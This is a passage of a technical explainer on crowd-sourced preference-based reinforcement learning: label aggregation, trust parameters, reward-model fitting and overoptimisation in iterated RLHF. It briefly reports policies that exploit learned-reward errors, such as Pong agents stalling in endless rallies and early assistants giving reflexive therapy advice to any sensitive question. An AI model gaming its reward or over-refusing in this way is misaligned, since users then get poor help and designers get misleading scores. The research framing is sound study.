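A large random reward undoes this because it already favours some segments before anyone has answered. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the first trust updates then favour whichever users happen to agree with it. That alone should give results near 50%, but 18% and 36% are well below that. A second cause is probably that a large random reward makes confident predictions that are wrong about half the time, which lowers the trust assigned to every user. Before rescaling, trust starts only just above zero, so it can turn negative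 for the whole crowd, and the program then inverts everyone's answers, including those of the reliable users. Results from an even larger random start fit this explanation. The success rate fell to 0% for three reliable users and one random one, and rose to 81.5% for one reliable user and three opposed ones, a crowd for which inverting everyone's answers is the right thing to do.

This failure is easy to avoid in practice. When the starting rewards were no larger than about what a newly created network normally gives, training found the right direction in at least 92% of runs for every tested crowd that had more reliable users than opposed ones.

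The researchers then simulated ten users in all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and opposed users, with 100 runs of each. Starting from zero, training found the correct direction in about 99% of runs when reliable users outnumbered opposed ones, and in about half when the two groups were equal. When opposed users outnumbered reliable ones, training produced the reversed reward. Random users made little difference, although many of them could make the result less consistent when the other two groups were nearly equal.

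The method needs reliable users to outnumber opposed ones, but they don't have to make up more than half the crowd. A crowd of four reliable, one opposed and five random users meets that requirement, though it falls short of the 51% that Chhan and colleagues assume. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the need for it. In a walking task with five simulated users and up to 5,000 comparisons, extra feedback helped much less when opposed users dominated than it did otherwise.

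### When the larger group is less accurate

In all of these mixtures, reliable and opposed users were equally consistent, so the side with more people also had more total reliability. The tests therefore can't show whether the number of people or their total reliability matters. Real groups may differ in both.

In one example, 15 users answer independently. Eight follow the ground-truth reward and are right 65% of the time. The other seven follow the opposite reward and give its preferred answer 90% of the time, so they are right 10% of the time. Chhan and colleagues' assumption holds, because eight of 15 is 53% and they set no minimum accuracy. But each of the eight has an edge (the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong) of 0.3, for a total of 2.4, while each of the seven has an edge of −0.8, for a total of −5.6.

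On an average query, 5.2 of the eight users and 0.7 of the other seven pick the correct segment. That makes 5.9 correct answers, but a majority of the 15 users is eight, so majority vote gets only 15% of queries right.

SML can do far better or far worse, depending on how the signs of its weights are chosen. The weights are either 0.3 for each of the eight and −0.8 for each of the seven, or the same numbers with the signs reversed. One rule is to make most of the weights positive, which follows from Parisi and colleagues' assumption that most voters beat chance. The eight then get positive weights, and SML inverts the votes of the seven, which become its best source of information. A similar rule is to make the sum of the weights positive, but here that gives the seven positive weights and inverts the votes of the eight.

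| How the program combines the 15 answers | Correct aggregate labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15% |
| SML, with most weights positive | 99.8% |
| SML, with a positive sum of weights | 0.2% |

A programmer might also choose the sign that makes SML agree more often with majority vote. In this crowd, that leads to the same bad result as the sum. Chhan and colleagues don't say how they set the sign. The choice would have made little difference in their walking experiments, where almost every simulated user was right more often than wrong, so both rules would pick the same sign. In a more divided crowd, it could determine whether the labels are right or reversed. Crowd-PrefRL recomputes the weights for each new batch, so the program has to choose the sign again each time, and one wrong choice reverses a whole batch of labels.

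TriTrust-PBRL would probably fail with these 15 users too, if they all answer the same number of queries. When the reward starts at zero, each answer pushes the reward model equally hard, so a user who is right with probability p gives an average push of p − 0.5 towards the truth. The eight contribute 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 towards it, and the seven contribute 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 away from it. Hosseini and colleagues describe their condition as a reliable majority, but the direction of the first step depends on the sum of p − 0.5 over all users. Counting users gives the same result only when they are about equally consistent.

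Parisi and colleagues point out that majority vote can do worse than chance even without a large opposing group, if most voters are only slightly better than random and one is much worse. For example, if four users are each right 52% of the time and a fifth is right 5% of the time, their majority is right on only 36% of queries.

Counting positive weights isn't always safe either. If the eight users were right only 51% of the time, their true weights would be very close to zero. With 1,000 queries, each estimated weight would have roughly a one in four chance of having the wrong sign. One such error is enough to change the count from eight positive and seven negative to seven positive and eight negative, and the program would then reverse all the labels.

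Which rule is better depends on the people in the crowd. The same 15 sets of answers could also come from seven careful users who follow the reward and eight confused ones who are right only 35% of the time. If designers think that opposed users are rare, and equally rare among very consistent and less consistent users, they should use the head count. If they think that almost nobody gives backwards answers 90% of the time, but that confused people are fairly common, they have good reason to believe the seven. Chhan and colleagues define the ground-truth reward as the one that most users follow, however imprecisely. Under that definition, the head count gives the right sign, while majority vote can fail even though the assumption is true.

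### Mistakes that most users share

So far, reliable users have made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a robot leaning forward looks faster than it is, and that on a fifth of queries this makes the slower segment look faster to everybody. Each user has an 80% chance of reporting the segment that looks faster. A user's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If 15 users were each right on 68% of queries and erred independently, their majority would be right on 93%. Here the majority is right on only 80%, and asking a thousand users would not raise the figure above that, because the majority nearly always picks the segment that looks faster, which is wrong on a fifth of queries.

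SML can't detect the problem. The covariance between two of these users is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, exactly what it would be if both were right 80% of the time and erred independently. SML therefore overrates everyone who makes the shared mistake. It also underrates anyone who doesn't. Imagine adding a careful user who isn't fooled by the lean and is right 90% of the time, an edge of 0.8. This user's covariance with each of the others is

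0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288,

where the first 0.6 measures how well appearances match the truth and the second how well the other user reports appearances. This is lower than the 0.36 between two users who are fooled, so the most accurate person in the crowd gets the smallest weight, 0.48 compared with 0.6 for everyone else.

The formula comes from Parisi and colleagues' analysis of a "cartel", a group of voters who pursue their own target. They had a small conspiracy in mind, but the same algebra applies when the group is most of the crowd and its target is a common mistake. They show that if the group's target is unrelated to the truth, SML uses only the votes of the side with the larger sum of squared edges, where each side's edges are measured against its own target. This makes SML robust against a small group. In simulations with 100 voters, SML was still nearly perfect when 20 of them pursued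 an unrelated target, while majority vote was far from perfect. But every method they tested failed once the group was too large.

The reward model then learns the mistake too. It receives the robot's joint angles and movements, so it can learn that clips of the robot leaning forward win comparisons, and the policy will learn to lean. An error unrelated to the behaviour, such as one caused by a bad camera angle that changes at random from clip to clip, would do less harm. The reward model doesn't receive the camera angle, so over many queries these errors act more like ordinary noise.

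The majority in the leaning example hasn't made a mistake by Chhan and colleagues' definition, because its answers follow a reward that includes leaning. A crowd that wants speed but misjudges it would give the same answers as a crowd that wants the robot to lean. Written instructions, like those given to the 2017 contractors, can also lead everyone to make the same error if the designers have described the wrong thing.

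### Fixing the direction from outside

Information from outside the crowd can remove the need for most users to share a reward. The program only has to choose between a reward and its reverse, so a few queries with trustworthy answers may be enough. In the 15-user example, SML's labels are either 99.8% right or 0.2% right, and one trusted answer would almost certainly show which. If the better direction gives labels that are only 80% right, going with the majority of 11 trusted answers would pick it about 99% of the time. This is far less work than measuring each user's accuracy. The program could fit the reward first and check the direction afterwards, since reversing all the rewards and trust parameters leaves the fit unchanged, but it would have to check before the policy starts training on the result.

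A designer could also join the crowd as a user whose trust is fixed at 1. In the theorem, each user's trust under one solution is their trust under the other multiplied by the same constant, *a*. If one user's trust is 1 under both, *a* must be 1, which rules out the reversed solution. If the theorem's conditions hold, one trusted user among 14 opposed ones would in principle determine the reward's direction, although training could still get stuck in the wrong direction if it started badly.

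Hosseini and colleagues list these external anchors as future work and tested none of them. They describe an earlier method by Czempin and others that uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose between saved versions of its model. That method also allows only zero or positive trust, so it can ignore an opposed user but can't learn from one.

It takes more trusted answers to detect and correct users' shared mistakes than to detect and correct a reward that points in the wrong direction. In the leaning example, the learned reward points in the right direction, and a handful of trusted answers would confirm this without revealing the error. Twenty trusted answers would contradict about four of the aggregate labels, enough to suggest that something is wrong. To correct the reward, designers would need trusted answers on the pairs where leaning misleads people, and they may not know which pairs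 those are.

Whoever supplies the trusted answers can also overrule the crowd. If the method is meant to find out what a community wants, a designer who uses their own answers to set the direction has partly decided the result in advance.

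## Fitting the reward and training the policy

Once the program has an aggregate label for each query, it fits a reward model to the labels and trains the robot's policy on that model's scores. Chhan and colleagues adapted their algorithm from PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 loop. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built PrefPPO in *B-Pref* for tests with a single simulated teacher. The main change in Chhan and colleagues' version is that a crowd answers each query and the program combines the answers.

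### One pass through the algorithm

The program starts with an untrained policy, an untrained reward model, an empty list of labels and an empty memory for the robot's experience. Before collecting any labels, it lets the robot explore. There is no learned reward yet, so the robot receives a reward for novelty, equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th most similar state it has visited. An unusual pose therefore receives a higher reward than one that resembles many earlier poses.

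In PrefPPO, this exploration phase lasts 32,000 steps. It doesn't teach the robot to walk, but it gives users more varied behavior to compare than falls alone. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) added the same kind of exploration to a similar method and got better results on two of three simulated robots.

The program then repeats these steps:

1. At regular intervals, it holds a query session. It picks a batch of pairs of 50-step segments and shows every pair to every user.
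2. It computes the SML weights from the answers and produces one label for each pair. (In the majority-vote version, it just counts.)
3. It adds the labelled pairs to the list, which still holds the labels from earlier sessions.
4. It refits the reward model to the list by gradient descent.
5. The robot practises with its current policy. The program stores each step together with the current reward model's score for it.
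6. The training algorithm changes the policy to raise those scores.
7. The program empties the memory and goes back to step 5, or to step 1 if the next session is due.

Step 7 of the published version is incomplete. If the program empties its only memory just before a session, there are no segments left to ask about. A working program therefore needs a separate record of past behaviour, which Lee and colleagues call an annotation buffer.

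Step 2 has little data. A session has 100 queries in two of Chhan and colleagues' tasks and 200 in the third, so each covariance between two users has a standard error of about 0.1 or 0.07, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 queries. The weights from one session can therefore separate the best users from the worst but can't reliably rank those in between. Because the same people answer in every session, pooling their answers from all sessions to date would improve the weights without requiring more queries.

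### What one label does to the reward model

Suppose the reward model scores a stride, A, 0.5 higher than a stumble, B. It then predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.62. The loss for each label is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. A label for A has a loss of −log 0.62 = 0.47, and a label for B has a loss of −log 0.38 = 0.97.

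Gradient descent changes the model to reduce this cost. The push on the difference in reward, Δ, is

y − σ(Δ),

where y is 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. A label for A pushes the difference up by 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and a label for B pushes it down by 0.62. If the program moves the difference by a tenth of the push, the first label takes it from 0.50 to 0.54 and the second takes it to 0.44.

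If A really is better, cancelling one wrong label takes about 1.6 correct ones. The imbalance grows as the model becomes more confident. At a difference of 2, a correct label pushes by 0.12 and a wrong one by 0.88, so cancelling one mistake takes more than seven correct labels.

The difference in predicted reward stops changing when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals the share of labels favouring A. If 62% of the labels favour A, the difference stays at 0.5. If 98% do, it grows to about 3.9. The consistency of the labels therefore affects the size of the learned rewards as well as their order. Combining several users' answers into one label makes the labels more consistent. If 15 users each pick A with probability 0.62, their majority picks it 84% of the time. A reward model fitted to the majority's labels would learn a difference of about 1.6, while one fitted to the individual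 answers would learn 0.5.

A label for A raises the scores of all 50 steps in A equally and lowers those of all 50 steps in B equally. A brief stumble in a good clip therefore gets as much credit as the strides around it, until other comparisons correct the mistake.

### Close votes and unanimous ones

Chhan and colleagues use hard labels, which name one winner however close the vote. A soft label could instead record the share of votes. If A wins 8 to 7, its soft label is 8/15, or 0.53. The prediction of 0.62 is then slightly too high, so training on this label shrinks the difference a little.

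| Vote for A | Label | Value of y | Push on a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–0 | Hard or soft | 1 | +0.38 |
| 8–7 | Hard | 1 | +0.38 |
| 8–7 | Soft, share of votes | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| 8–7 | Soft, probability that A is better | 0.70 | +0.08 |

The last row shows why designers need a view on what causes disagreement. The share of votes is a good soft label if people disagree because the two segments are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But suppose everyone makes careless mistakes 30% of the time, however different the segments are. An 8–7 vote then means that A is better with probability 0.70, assuming independent errors and no prior reason to favour either segment. Using 0.70 as the label increases the difference, so the same 15 answers can push the reward model in either direction, depending on which explanation the designers assume.

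Chhan and colleagues didn't test soft labels, and the closest evidence comes from single simulated teachers. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues found that a teacher who could call near-ties equal was more useful for training a four-legged robot than one who always had to pick the better segment, which suggests that information about closeness can help. They also softened every label by the same amount, from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05, with a teacher who made mistakes 10% of the time. The gain was marginal, but labels softened this way don't show which votes were close.

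### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Every refit changes the reward that the policy should maximise. An early reward model might give a quick shuffle 0.8 per step because users preferred it to falling over. Once users have compared shuffles with proper strides, the next model might give the same shuffle 0.2. If the program still has thousands of shuffling steps stored with the old score, it will go on training the robot to shuffle.

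Chhan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from experience that the current policy has just produced. After each batch of practice, PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. It also limits how far one batch can change the policy. With their settings, the quantity PPO maximises stops rising once a good action is 1.4 times as likely as it was before the update. PPO then discards the batch, and the current reward model scores the next one.

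PPO still carries some information over from the old reward. It trains a second network to predict future reward and uses those predictions to judge which actions did "better than expected". If that network predicts a total of 10 from a certain position and the new reward model gives only 6 for the same behaviour, PPO will rate ordinary actions as worse than expected until the predictions adjust to the new reward.

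PPO's larger drawback is that it needs a lot of practice, because it discards its experience after using it. Off-policy algorithms need less because they reuse old experience, but out-of-date scores affect them most. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) and solves this problem by relabelling. After every refit, it uses the new reward model to replace all the old scores in memory. This takes some computation but no new practice or answers from users.

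In Lee and colleagues' tests with simulated answers, relabelling significantly improved performance on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 queries, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. With the same number of queries, the full method, PEBBLE, matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. The team's PPO-based version of the 2017 method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 queries. PEBBLE also explored first and chose its queries differently, so this comparison changes several things at once. *B-Pref* gives a fairer comparison, with the same exploration and query selection for both methods, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments.

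PEBBLE also reports experiments in which its researchers answered the queries themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, and a walking robot to use both legs with 200. With the benchmark's hand-written reward, the walker had got top scores while using only one leg. As with the 2017 backflip, these human answers came from the people who built the method and knew what they wanted.

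Other techniques limit how much the scores change. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. Because comparisons never determine the zero point, a refit could add 1 to every step's reward or subtract 1. In a task that ends when the robot falls, adding 1 would reward the robot for staying up, while subtracting 1 would reward it for falling as soon as possible. Rescaling limits these shifts, but it can't correct a stored score if the new model ranks the behaviour differently.

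PrefPPO and PEBBLE instead limit each step's score to between −1 and 1. Both also train an ensemble of three reward models to make the learned reward more stable. If one model's scores change too much after a few new labels, averaging the three models' scores reduces the effect by about two-thirds. Averaging doesn't help when all three models learn the same mistake from the same wrong labels. Bounding and averaging can be combined with either PPO or relabelling.

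### When the labelling stops

Chhan and colleagues trained each policy for 4 million steps. Their settings allow 100 queries every 32,000 steps, up to 1,000, for the two-legged walker and the running robot. They allow 200 queries at a time, up to 2,000, for the four-legged robot. Both schedules allow ten sessions, which would finish after about 320,000 steps. If so, the crowd stops answering after the first 8% of training, and the policy trains for the rest of the run with a reward model that no longer changes.

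This calculation assumes that the 32,000 steps are a total across all parallel copies of the simulation. There are 32 copies for two of the tasks and 16 for the four-legged robot. If each copy had to complete 32,000 steps between sessions, ten sessions would take at least 5 million steps, more than the whole run. The early finish is therefore more likely, although Chhan and colleagues don't state it.

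An early finish means that the changing reward is a problem only near the start, but also that users never compare examples of the robot's later behaviour. In the two smaller experiments, they see at most 100,000 steps, or 2.5% of what the robot does, nearly all from when it is still learning the basics. The final policy therefore depends on how well the reward model generalises from clumsy walking to good walking.

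### Did better labels produce better policies?

Chhan and colleagues compared labels from SML, labels from majority vote and perfect labels from the true reward on three simulated locomotion tasks (Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk and Cheetah-run). All the users were simulated. The researchers picked two crowds of 15, one in which SML's label error rate was about 4 percentage points lower than majority vote's, and one in which the two methods were about equally accurate.

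With the first crowd, policies trained on SML labels scored higher on all three tasks than policies trained on majority-vote labels. On Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, they scored nearly as high as policies trained on perfect labels. With the second crowd, the differences were generally smaller. We would expect this pattern if more accurate labels lead to better policies.

The evidence is still thin because it comes from only two crowds, so it's hard to tell how much the results depended on the particular users. The first crowd is also near the top of the range in the earlier label tests, so a typical crowd would probably benefit less.

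The researchers ran each version ten times and dropped the two best and two worst runs by final score to reduce the effect of outliers. This can hide the fact that a method fails in two runs out of ten, which someone who wants to train a robot would need to know. Dropping runs also makes the results look more precise than they are. If final scores follow a normal distribution, a standard error calculated in the usual way from the remaining six runs is roughly 30% too small.

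According to the paper's abstract, agents trained with Crowd-PrefRL usually outperform agents trained on any individual user's preferences. But the researchers didn't train any policy on a single user's preferences in the experiment. They compared SML with the best individual user only on label accuracy. It is reasonable to expect better labels to give a better policy, but they didn't test this for individual users.

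### Whether small gains compound

A gain of 4 percentage points means about four fewer wrong labels in a session of 100. Most of the avoided errors are probably on nearly equal pairs, because the simulated users disagree most on those, and a wrong label on such a pair does limited harm. Chhan and colleagues still believe that the gains compound, because better labels in one session produce a better reward model and then a better policy, and later sessions benefit too.

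This is a conjecture, and their results don't distinguish it from a simpler explanation. Having 40 fewer mistakes among 1,000 labels should make the reward model somewhat better even if the early labels don't affect the later queries. The policy could then be much better because it trains on that reward model for millions of steps.

The researchers could test the conjecture by labelling all the queries from a single training run with both methods, fitting a reward model to each set of labels, and training a new policy on each model. If SML's advantage were as large as in the full loop, compounding would not be needed to explain it. If it were much smaller, the rest of the full-loop advantage would have to come from early labels affecting later behaviour and queries.

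Another test would use SML for the first five sessions and majority vote for the last five, then reverse the order in a second set of runs. If the gains from better labels compound, they should be larger when those labels come first. These experiments would need several crowds and all ten runs of each version, but with simulated users they would require only computing time.

*B-Pref* provides more direct evidence that label errors matter in general. Both PrefPPO and PEBBLE performed fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly when a simulated teacher was wrong 10% of the time. That error rate is larger than the 4-point gap between SML and majority vote, so the result supports cleaning up labels but doesn't show how much a 4-point improvement would help.

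### One opposed user among four

Hosseini and colleagues added their trust parameters to PEBBLE and changed only how it fits the reward. They simulated four users, three reliable and one who consistently preferred the worse segment. Each result is an average over ten runs.

If a reward model gives every user's answers equal weight, one opposed user out of four can greatly shrink the reward differences it learns. Suppose the true difference between two segments is 3, so that a reliable user picks the better one 95% of the time and the opposed user picks it 5% of the time. Together the four users pick it 73% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their answers would put the difference at about 1. However large the true difference, the fitted one can't exceed 1.1, because at least a quarter of the labels will be wrong. The model still ranks the segments correctly, but it scores excellent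 behaviour only a little higher than good behaviour. Inverting the opposed user's answers removes this limit.

The policies improved accordingly. In Sweep-Into, a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. With trust parameters, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for SAC trained on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE stayed close to zero, as did MCP, which mixes comparisons together to dilute the wrong ones. RIME, which tries to detect individual comparisons that are probably wrong, reached about half the success rate of the trust method. On Cheetah-Run, the trust method scored about 800, while RIME, again the best of the three alternatives, scored 570. The trust method also did much better than ordinary PEBBLE at opening a door.

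The gaps were smaller when the fourth user answered at random. All the methods then learned Sweep-Into, and the trust method finished closest to SAC. On Cheetah-Run it matched SAC, but its lead over the others was smaller. Most of the advantage therefore comes from inverting an opposed user's answers, which RIME and MCP were not designed to do. The simulated opponent also suits the method unusually well, because a person with a different aim would rarely want the exact opposite of what the others want.

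These experiments can't show whether trust parameters are better than SML, because SML needs several answers to each query and here every query had only one.

### How much feedback it took

The same researchers varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 5,000 on Walker-Walk, with five simulated users and five runs for each combination. When most users were reliable, scores were already fairly high at 500 comparisons and largely stopped improving at 2,000 to 3,000. With two reliable users, two random ones and one opposed, the score was 533 at 500 comparisons, roughly half its eventual value.

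Replacing that opposed user with a third random one cut the score at 500 comparisons to 263. Across four such pairs of crowds, having an opposed user instead of a random one raised the score by an average of 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000, and one of the four pairs didn't show it even with little feedback. This roughly matches the theory, because a random user adds only noise, which matters less as the other users' answers accumulate.

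Chhan and colleagues' crowd gave 15,000 answers for the same walking task. We can't attribute the whole reduction in answers to trust parameters, because PEBBLE usually learns more from a given number of labels than PrefPPO, and the two studies simulated their users differently.

### Trust parameters against error rates

Hosseini and colleagues also compared their method with what they call a Dawid–Skene learner. This learner uses the Crowd-BT rule and fits each user's qₖ together with the reward model, instead of estimating a correct answer for each query as the original Dawid–Skene procedure does.

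In a test on Walker-Walk with two reliable users, two random ones and one opposed, the trust method scored above 800 after 200,000 steps, while the Dawid–Skene learner scored about 400. The trust method then held steady at about 950. The Dawid–Skene learner levelled off at about 850 and fell to roughly 700 near the end.

This doesn't show that a trust parameter describes a user better than an error rate does. The full trust method also gives less weight to low-trust users, and without that extra weighting it levelled off at about 550, well below the Dawid–Skene learner. A fair comparison would give the Dawid–Skene learner a similar weighting, based on how far each qₖ is from 0.5 (the value for random answers), and would use more than one task and more than one mixture of users.

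## Repeating the two steps over many rounds

As policy training changes the robot's behaviour, the reward model soon has to score behaviour that users have not compared. New comparisons supply the missing labels, but more are needed once the policy changes again.

### Labels collected only at the start

In one version of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested training without the repetition by collecting all the labels at the beginning instead of throughout. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game.

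The resulting agents did poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to strange behaviour. In Pong, a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so early comparisons provide evidence that missing is bad but almost none about winning. Once the agent could keep a rally going, a few new comparisons between a rally and a winning shot would have provided that evidence.

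In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot labels from the untrained policy and the rest at a gradually falling rate. After T steps of training, the rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000).

The labeling rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps and a third after 4 million, but never reaches zero. In a run of 4 million steps, about 35% of the labels would be collected in the first 320,000 steps. Judging by their settings, Chhan and colleagues seem to have collected all of their labels in that period.

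### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

Overoptimisation means that a policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its score on the ground-truth reward stalls or falls. It happens because a policy trained to score highly also learns behaviour that the reward model mistakenly overrates.

Suppose a policy can choose among 100 responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring response scores about 3.5 above the mean, half from real quality and half from error. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, because the errors are no larger than the real differences in quality. If a few errors are much larger, the top-scoring response will usually have one of those errors, and its true quality may be no better than average.

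Fresh labels are very useful because the policy produces the responses that the reward model overrates. Users see these responses in the next batch of queries, and their answers correct the most misleading scores.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained at Anthropic on crowdworkers' comparisons. At an early stage, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers think they had over-optimised for harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, they had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, so the labels showed what to avoid but not how to answer a difficult request well. More rounds of the same question would not have supplied that information.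 The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

For language models, researchers measure the distance between two policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response y that the new policy has written to a prompt x. Divide its probability under the new policy, π, by its probability under the old one, π₀, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average over many such responses:

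KL(π, π₀) = average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is zero if the two are identical. A value of 3 nats means that a typical response from the new policy is about 20 times as probable under the new policy as under the old one.

Trained policies move much further than this. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that the average ratio exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion, in Bai and colleagues' training runs. They conclude that a fixed set of comparisons is unlikely to cover what the trained policy writes. However, the ratio exaggerates how unfamiliar the new responses are, because small changes multiply over a long text. If every word in a 250-word response becomes 10% more probable, the ratio for the whole response is about e²⁴.

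Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the shift makes the reward estimate inconsistent, meaning that it may not approach the right values however many comparisons of the old policy's responses the program collects. They reweight the old comparisons instead of asking for new ones. Roughly speaking, if the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce a certain pair of responses, that pair counts three times as much when the program refits the reward model. This led to significantly better policies than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot data. But reweighting can only emphasise behaviour that someone has already compared, so it can't teach the reward model that a winning shot in Pong is good if no labelled clip contains one.

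### What to carry over from one round to the next

At the start of a new round, a designer has several batches of labels, several reward models and several versions of the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) groups the possible ways to use these into three choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | All labels so far; only the latest batch; a sample from every batch, with the total size held constant |
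| Reward that the policy maximises | The latest reward model; the mean or the minimum of all the models' scores; one model whose weights are the average of theirs |
| Policy at the start of the round | The original policy; the last round's policy; a blend of the two |

Reusing old labels adds no collection cost, but it takes computing time. With four equal batches, training on all labels so far means processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches over the four rounds, compared with four if each round uses only the latest batch. Old labels can also outnumber the new ones that matter most. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained on only the last 3,000 labels so that new behaviour would have enough influence.

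Combining reward models is another way to keep information from earlier rounds. One can average their scores, as in the ensembles described earlier, or take the minimum, which prevents a single model's high score from making a bad response look good. Both methods require running every model on every response. Averaging the models' weights instead produces a single model to run.

For the policy, continuing from the last round saves training time but also keeps any bad habits it picked up. Restarting removes the bad habits along with everything else. The blend moves the starting point part of the way from where the last round began to where it finished:

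new start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last trained policy,

where the program applies the formula to the networks' weights and η is between 0 and 1.

### A controlled test of the choices

Wolf and colleagues compared these options in simulation, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing methods that learn from feedback. Their policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, first fine-tuned on example responses. Their reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. Its score also served as the ground-truth reward, so the researchers could see overoptimisation directly.

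In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the 7B model labelled the pairs. The program then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The researchers ran four rounds and tested the policies on 2,000 other prompts. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except for one that they had the resources to run only four times.

The reward used in PPO included a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. The penalty was 0.0001 per nat, so a policy 200 nats away lost only 0.02 in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.02 changes a 50% preference to 50.5%, so the penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation.

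In the first round, the ground-truth score collapsed and became negative beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original policy each time kept positive scores even at that distance, regardless of which labels the reward model was trained on.

Training on all the labels worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round that reward model had 4,000 labels, while the alternatives had 1,000, so the result doesn't show that old labels are as useful as new ones. With 1,000 labels, a sample from all four batches did only slightly better than the latest batch alone, so the amount of data probably explains most of the benefit. Even that small difference is uncertain, because the latest-batch configuration is the one with only four seeds.

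Combining reward models gave no clear benefit over using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked much better, and almost as well as training on all the labels.

Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust option. When training continued from the last round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average ground-truth score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. One reason is that long training makes a policy's responses less varied, which leaves less for the next round to improve. Blended policies improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarted ones, and blending did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most.

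Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The average scores of the reward model and the 7B model moved closer together, but their full score distributions still diverged when a policy moved far enough from its starting point, which a designer looking only at averages could miss.

Chhan and colleagues keep all the labels, as this study recommends, but they also continue training the same policy, which it advises against. The advice to restart may not apply to their robots. Restarting would lose much more progress, because an untrained robot cannot stay upright, while a fine-tuned language model can already write reasonable responses. Their frequent query sessions also give the policy less time to overoptimise before the next correction, though this protection ends with the last session.

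### One labeller instead of a crowd

One scoring model supplied every label in Wolf and colleagues' study, so a shared reward was built into the design. The study can show how a reward model approaches a single target over several rounds, but not what happens over those rounds when users have different rewards.

Keeping labels from earlier rounds works well only if they still describe the reward most users share, and that reward could change. Suppose eight of 15 users prefer speed and seven prefer height, and two of the eight leave after the second round. The majority now prefers height, seven to six. A program that keeps all its labels would train on two batches that favour speed and later ones that favour height, with nothing to indicate that the crowd had changed.

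The second is that the majority may not have a consistent ranking. Ye and colleagues call a single reward function a strong assumption, especially for preferences pooled across different groups. Suppose three users compare three ways of walking, A, B and C. One user ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. If each round used only the latest labels, the policy could go from C to B to A and back to C without ever settling, even though a majority preferred each change. This can't happen if a fixed majority shares one ranking, apart from random errors, so the shared-reward assumption also makes it possible for the rounds to converge.

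Users may also disagree more, or about different things, as the policy improves, which a single labeller can't reveal.

### When retraining preserves a mistake

New labels usually correct the reward model, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes conditions in which the labels reinforce the model's errors. The policy's behaviour determines which examples the next reward model learns from. If the policy settles in a region that the reward model overrates, most new examples come from that region. A reward model too simple to represent the true reward may then fit those examples in a way that keeps the policy there.

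The researchers derive a correction from the policy's effect on future reward models. Ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed. A policy that took its own influence into account would also consider how each response will change the next model. In the simplest version, where the reward model learns from scores instead of comparisons, the corrected score is

r − γ(r − U)s,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true value, s measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If the model overrates a response, r is greater than U and the correction lowers its score.

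U is unknown in practice, so the researchers estimate the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining lowers a response's score from 3.0 to 2.6, the old score was probably too high, and the new one may be too. The correction lowers it further, to 2.2 if it subtracts the same amount again.

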